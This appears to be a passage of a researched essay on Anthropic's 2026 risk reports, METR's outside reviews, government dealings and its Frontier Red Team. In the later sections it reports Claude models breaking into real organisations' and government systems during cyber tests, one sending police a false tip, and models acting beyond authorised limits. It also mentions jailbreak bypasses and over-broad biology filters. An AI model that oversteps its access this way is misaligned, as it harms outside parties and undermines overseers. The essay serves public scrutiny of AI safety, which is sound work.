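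METR also wrote an updated review that took account of the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the case inadequate. It recommended larger surveys with better framing and finer-grained answers, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

### The August report

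Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's analysis of the 186-page document, the company raised its risk rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also revised its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. It rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models.

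The classifier gap shows both the value and the limits of these reports. Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing failure in the safeguards it most often cites as evidence of caution, as version 3.0 requires it to do for notable lapses. But its published account of those safeguards had been wrong for most of a year, and readers had no way to know.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points without changing its conclusions. He also finds it odd to leave cyber risks out of the main threats. The Trust had not used its new power to demand an outside review, and he thinks it should next time.

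METR still reviewed two sections, publishing its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and its review of the automated research section on 5 November, almost ten and twelve weeks after the report came out. Mowshowitz headed his discussion of METR's October work "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", the same combination as in May.

The delay matters because Anthropic kept building models. Version 3.4 allows a Risk Report to leave out the last 30 days before publication, so the August report did not have to cover anything after mid-July. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes two unreleased models that finished training after mid-July, one in August or September and the other in September or October.

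### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic published system cards more often than Risk Reports, and by the autumn the cards included estimates of how much faster its research was moving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reports estimates of at least 1.5 times in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in a card for a Haiku model. Both are below the doubling in the policy's threshold, although the first is only a minimum.

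On 5 November METR published a separate investigation of how much AI was accelerating work at Anthropic. After about 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews, it estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on the company's benchmark index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not.

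The acceleration came mainly from AI helping human researchers, with fully autonomous work playing a smaller part. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for missing this possibility. Staff surveys were consistent with it. The Indian Express reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average. METR found such answers hard to interpret, and if people had become 12 times as productive, it would be unclear why progress had only doubled.

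Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose colleagues carried out the investigation, said it looked as though Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. The evidence is borderline, with a central estimate just under a doubling and an interval that extends well to either side. Anthropic's definition also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident.

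If Anthropic agreed with Cotra, it would have to treat its models as highly capable. Outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports would become compulsory, and the promises about competitors could apply. Even then, Anthropic would have to delay only if it had a clear lead or all its close competitors could make strong safety arguments.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, while METR was working on that investigation, Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As part of this call, Anthropic committed to having outside researchers work within the company as embedded third-party evaluators. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR's investigation had begun well before this commitment and was separate from it, but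 showed why such evaluators were a good idea.

METR had scores for unreleased models, historical data on training efficiency, records of spending on AI agents, internal documents and about 15 interviews with key staff. Someone with that access can discover that a model is already in use before any report mentions it. They can also ask the people who ran a test how hard they tried to elicit the ability, or check the original survey answers to see whether any were left out. Earlier in the year, a METR staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities that reading documents would not have revealed.

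Even when outside evaluators have access, the public may not learn what they find. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose its level of access, the fact that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they did. In a few cases Anthropic had also withheld information from METR as too sensitive. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on AI companies for access and free use of their models.

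By 16 October, Anthropic had agreed to give six METR researchers the same access as employees. Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed the decision, but one, Jacob Krell, argued that six people cannot audit a company of this kind. Anthropic had compared the evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people would struggle just to read the internal risk reviews, training records and incident reports while also designing their own tests. METR's publications index, which runs to 5 November, lists no report from an embedded team.

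## What the team's findings have done in dealings with governments

Heaton wrote that the team works with "key national security and policy actors", but he named none of them. Before the team existed, Anthropic told the British government, in a response titled *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, that a former UK official led its red-teaming of severe threats and was launching a new research team to speed up that work. The description fits Logan Graham, who became head of the Frontier Red Team.

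### Government testers and Congress in 2025

Six weeks after Heaton's post, Anthropic named three government bodies that match his phrase. Two were the American AI Safety Institute and the British AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested its models before release under voluntary agreements. Anthropic used their latest analysis when it set the safety level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This is a documented link between government testing and a decision under the RSP, but the information went from the governments to the company. Anthropic did not explain what the institutes had found, or whether it would have kept the model at ASL-2 without their analysis.

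The third was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Because nuclear weapons information is so sensitive, NNSA staff tested Claude in a classified environment and produced the findings themselves. They adapted methods Anthropic had shared from its work on finding and reducing risks in other weapons fields. Anthropic called the arrangement a success, but outsiders can't verify that.

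Anthropic also took test results to Congress, testifying at a House hearing in June 2025 that, in its internal tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 could answer questions about biological weapons. Representative Haley Stevens cited the result in a written follow-up question. In its written answers, Anthropic (2025) asked Congress to give the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a permanent basis in law so that it could test domestic and foreign models. Anthropic was reporting an unflattering result about a competitor, though it was at least asking for an agency that could repeat the test.

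A more direct response came that November, when a House committee invited Amodei to testify after Anthropic reported that hackers affiliated with China had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in a cyberattack. According to the Washington Examiner's *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*, the committee's letter called the incident consequential because it showed what a state-backed attacker could do with commercial AI. But the incident was real misuse of a released product, not a result from the team's tests.

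### Mythos Preview and who could use it

In early 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so capable at cyberattacks. Anthropic offered it to selected partners for defensive work through Project Glasswing, a programme that used Claude to find software vulnerabilities. *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* (Revell, 2026) attributes the launch of Glasswing to models' new ability to hack devices and steal money.

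The effect on governments is harder to trace. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview in April, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. CISA, the agency that defends civilian government networks, reportedly had no access. AISI had access, but central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried that they were at a disadvantage. Because the release was restricted, public bodies without access had to rely on what they heard about the model. It isn't clear how much of this uneven access Anthropic chose and how much came from its quarrel with the Pentagon.

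Amodei visited the White House in mid-April, and relations reportedly improved. The dispute had been over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). The visit came after the cyber findings on Mythos, but the timing alone doesn't show that they improved relations.

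OpenAI made a different decision that month about a similar model, GPT-5.5, and released it to the public with safeguards. AISI rated it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks, and it seemed only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out an attack. AISI's experts had needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version. AISI had relevant evidence about both models, but the companies decided what to release. In Transformer, Shakeel Hashim complained that the public was at the mercy of "a private company grading its own homework", and added that nothing would stop Anthropic from doing the same.

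### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Two months later, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

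Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) attributes the directive to a reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards rather than to the team's warnings about cyber abilities. The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. After reviewing what it believed was the underlying report, the company concluded that the bypass was narrow and had turned up only minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the bypass sound trivial, but others could check its claim that public models including GPT-5.5 could do the same thing.

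Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at release that narrow bypasses were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually. The disagreement was therefore about how much remaining risk justifies a recall, which the testing could not settle. Anthropic argued that the government's standard, if applied to every company, would stop essentially all new releases.

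According to The Washington Post, some members of Congress asked what "principled distinctions" the government was drawing between advanced models, since OpenAI also had one with powerful cyber abilities. The earlier feud raises the possibility that officials had singled Anthropic out, but doesn't prove it.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. By September, it counted a newer version, Mythos 5.1, among its production models. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. Amodei argued for the same power in an essay that June.

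By August the White House had a framework for AI that it had not published. Hashim argued in *A secret AI framework won't work* that outside experts could improve the framework and help check that people were following it if they could read it. Secrecy also makes the influence of Anthropic's tests harder to judge, because outsiders can't tell what officials do when the company gives them a finding.

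### From release decisions to "coordination"

Heaton described the team as part of both the policy and research organisations. Anthropic's 2026 job advertisement *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Emerging Risks)* listed it under the policy organisation alone. In March 2026, Anthropic brought the team into the new Anthropic Institute, together with the teams that study AI's effects on society and the economy. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute, which is responsible for telling the public what the company learns from building its models and for working with outsiders on the risks.

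A separate Public Policy team under Sarah Heck does Anthropic's lobbying and handles subjects on which the company already has a position, such as export controls. This keeps the researchers who produce the evidence at some distance from the people who use it to lobby, though they all work for the same company. Transformer reported that Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier.

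The team's stated purpose also changed. On its 2025 blog, Anthropic hoped that the team's research on AI and national security would be useful to policymakers, civil society and other researchers. By November 2026, the aim stated on Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page was to "accelerate coordination around AI safety" by producing evidence of emerging risks and prototyping defences. Anthropic doesn't mention the RSP in this statement. The defences include a vulnerability scanner that open-source projects can opt into, based on what the team learned from Glasswing. The team had also used Claude to prove security properties in more than 100 open-source libraries.

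A chief executive deciding whether to release a model needs to know about weak and ambiguous results, but someone trying to persuade governments to coordinate will be tempted to lead with the alarming ones. The team's new mission doesn't require this, but the temptation gives readers a reason to ask for the full results.

On 23 July 2026, Revell reported Graham's call for industry-wide safety standards. Graham warned that models can hack systems, blackmail users and attempt to improve themselves. On the same day, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations because it had found signs that its models might have escaped from them.

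### Break-ins during Anthropic's own tests

Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Irregular, an outside firm, ran the test environments. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed the break-ins.

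Anthropic found these incidents itself and published them a week after starting to look. But it began looking only after a competitor's disclosure, and the earliest of the three dated from April. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, saw nothing to suggest that the company's own systems would ever have caught them.

Anthropic's first search also missed a break-in, because the AI agent it used to pick out the relevant test records overlooked a set of them. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had been responsible for a fourth break-in in January 2026, the month before the company published its first Risk Report, which covered the same model. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September.

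Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million records, including everything from the Frontier Red Team, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. It found nothing else as serious. It also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, and allowed employees to share confidential information with the investigators. Preparing for that investigation had already led Anthropic to uncover an incident.

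### What Anthropic told Congress

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more with the test set-up than with the models, which had taken their environment to be a simulation.

Casar and 21 other members of Congress questioned this in a letter of 10 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They pointed out that the evidence for what the models believed seemed to be the models' own written reasoning. Anthropic's earlier research had shown that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour. The members asked whether the company had tested the stated belief in any other way.

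Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" because the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. In particular, it had not disclosed how many times in the past year models used inside the company had acted outside their authorised limits. He acknowledged that Anthropic had run follow-up experiments, but it had given him very little information about the results.

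Those results undermined the July account. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic blamed two alignment problems as well as poor operational security. In the September assessment, it named the two problems as biased reasoning and recklessness. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 at various points in the incident that worried Anthropic most and changed the evidence in front of the model. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

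The correction came after the members' question, but the question may not have caused it. Anthropic had written in July that it needed to do more testing and was talking to METR about a review.

Nathan Calvin, who had also criticised the rewritten RSP, accused Anthropic of downplaying the incidents to legislators. In the list of complaints that Mowshowitz reproduced, Calvin cited a letter to Congress in which the company called them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and added that Anthropic later walked this back. The sentence is defensible if read narrowly, since the September assessment found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task. But a legislator could easily take it to mean that the models had behaved acceptably, and the assessment found that they had not. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that the company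 could have handled the letter better and took responsibility, though he seemed to think that some errors of this kind were inevitable.

Anthropic disclosed more incidents on 9 October, some involving federal, state and local government websites. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* describes one in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic considered the incidents less severe than some earlier ones. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company had also restricted some of its models' internet access during training.

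That day, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models. The timing suggests that Anthropic's report prompted the announcement, although similar incidents at OpenAI had been adding to the pressure for months. If so, Anthropic's admission of its own failures affected government rules more visibly than any of the team's capability tests did.

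### The argument over motives

Critics had questioned Anthropic's motives long before the incidents. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that the company was frightening governments into rules that would suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei sincerely believed what they said. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a safety commentator who accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere but thought the company made it seem acceptable for anyone to build dangerous AI.

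Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, made a similar charge about Mythos in April 2026. He compared Anthropic's approach to announcing a bomb and then selling the shelter, and called it "incredible marketing". AISI's tests of OpenAI's own model suggest that the danger was real. But a true warning can also be good marketing for the company that issues it, so showing that the staff are sincere doesn't settle whether governments are getting a complete picture.

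Sacks was still attacking the company that August, saying that Dario Amodei wanted an AI version of the DMV, the American offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*). Kahn replied that plenty of industries do well under safety regulation.

The dispute became more specific when a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked. The draft was a variation on the FRONTIER Act. CFO Dive explains that the act would let the Commerce Department suspend or restrict an advanced model after finding in writing that it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Mowshowitz found Anthropic's draft stronger than the act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin objected that the draft seemed designed to stop states from blocking dangerous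 models while setting an enormously high bar for the federal government to do so.

In June, according to The American Bazaar, Anthropic had urged the government not to block state AI laws until federal standards were in place. The draft technically fit that position because it would have created federal standards. But if those standards were as hard to use as Calvin feared, Anthropic would have traded state laws that could stop it for federal rules that probably wouldn't.

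Amodei replied to Calvin that over the past year Anthropic had done more for safety, to its own disadvantage, than the complaints suggested. It had supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and had wanted a stronger version. Its filters against biological misuse blocked enough legitimate work that competitors advertised their own looser filters. It also refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. These sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic cares about the risks it describes. They are a weaker answer to the complaint about the draft bill, which was that Anthropic wanted to limit who could overrule it. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also accepted that the company could have handled the draft better.

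### Outside audits

After Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wrote, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system". Illinois now requires outside audits under SB 315. Another Illinois proposal, HB 4705 and its Senate counterpart SB 3261, would have auditors verify that companies comply with their own safety policies. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, gave the proposal its support in April 2026.

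An audit of this kind would help with some of the problems of 2026. An auditor with access to the test records could have asked who was checking them for unexpected internet traffic, which Casar was still asking Anthropic in September. But an auditor who can only check a company's conduct against its own policy is limited by what the company chose to include. Anthropic's RSP still has no threshold for cyber abilities, so it would have given an auditor no cyber limit to apply to Mythos.
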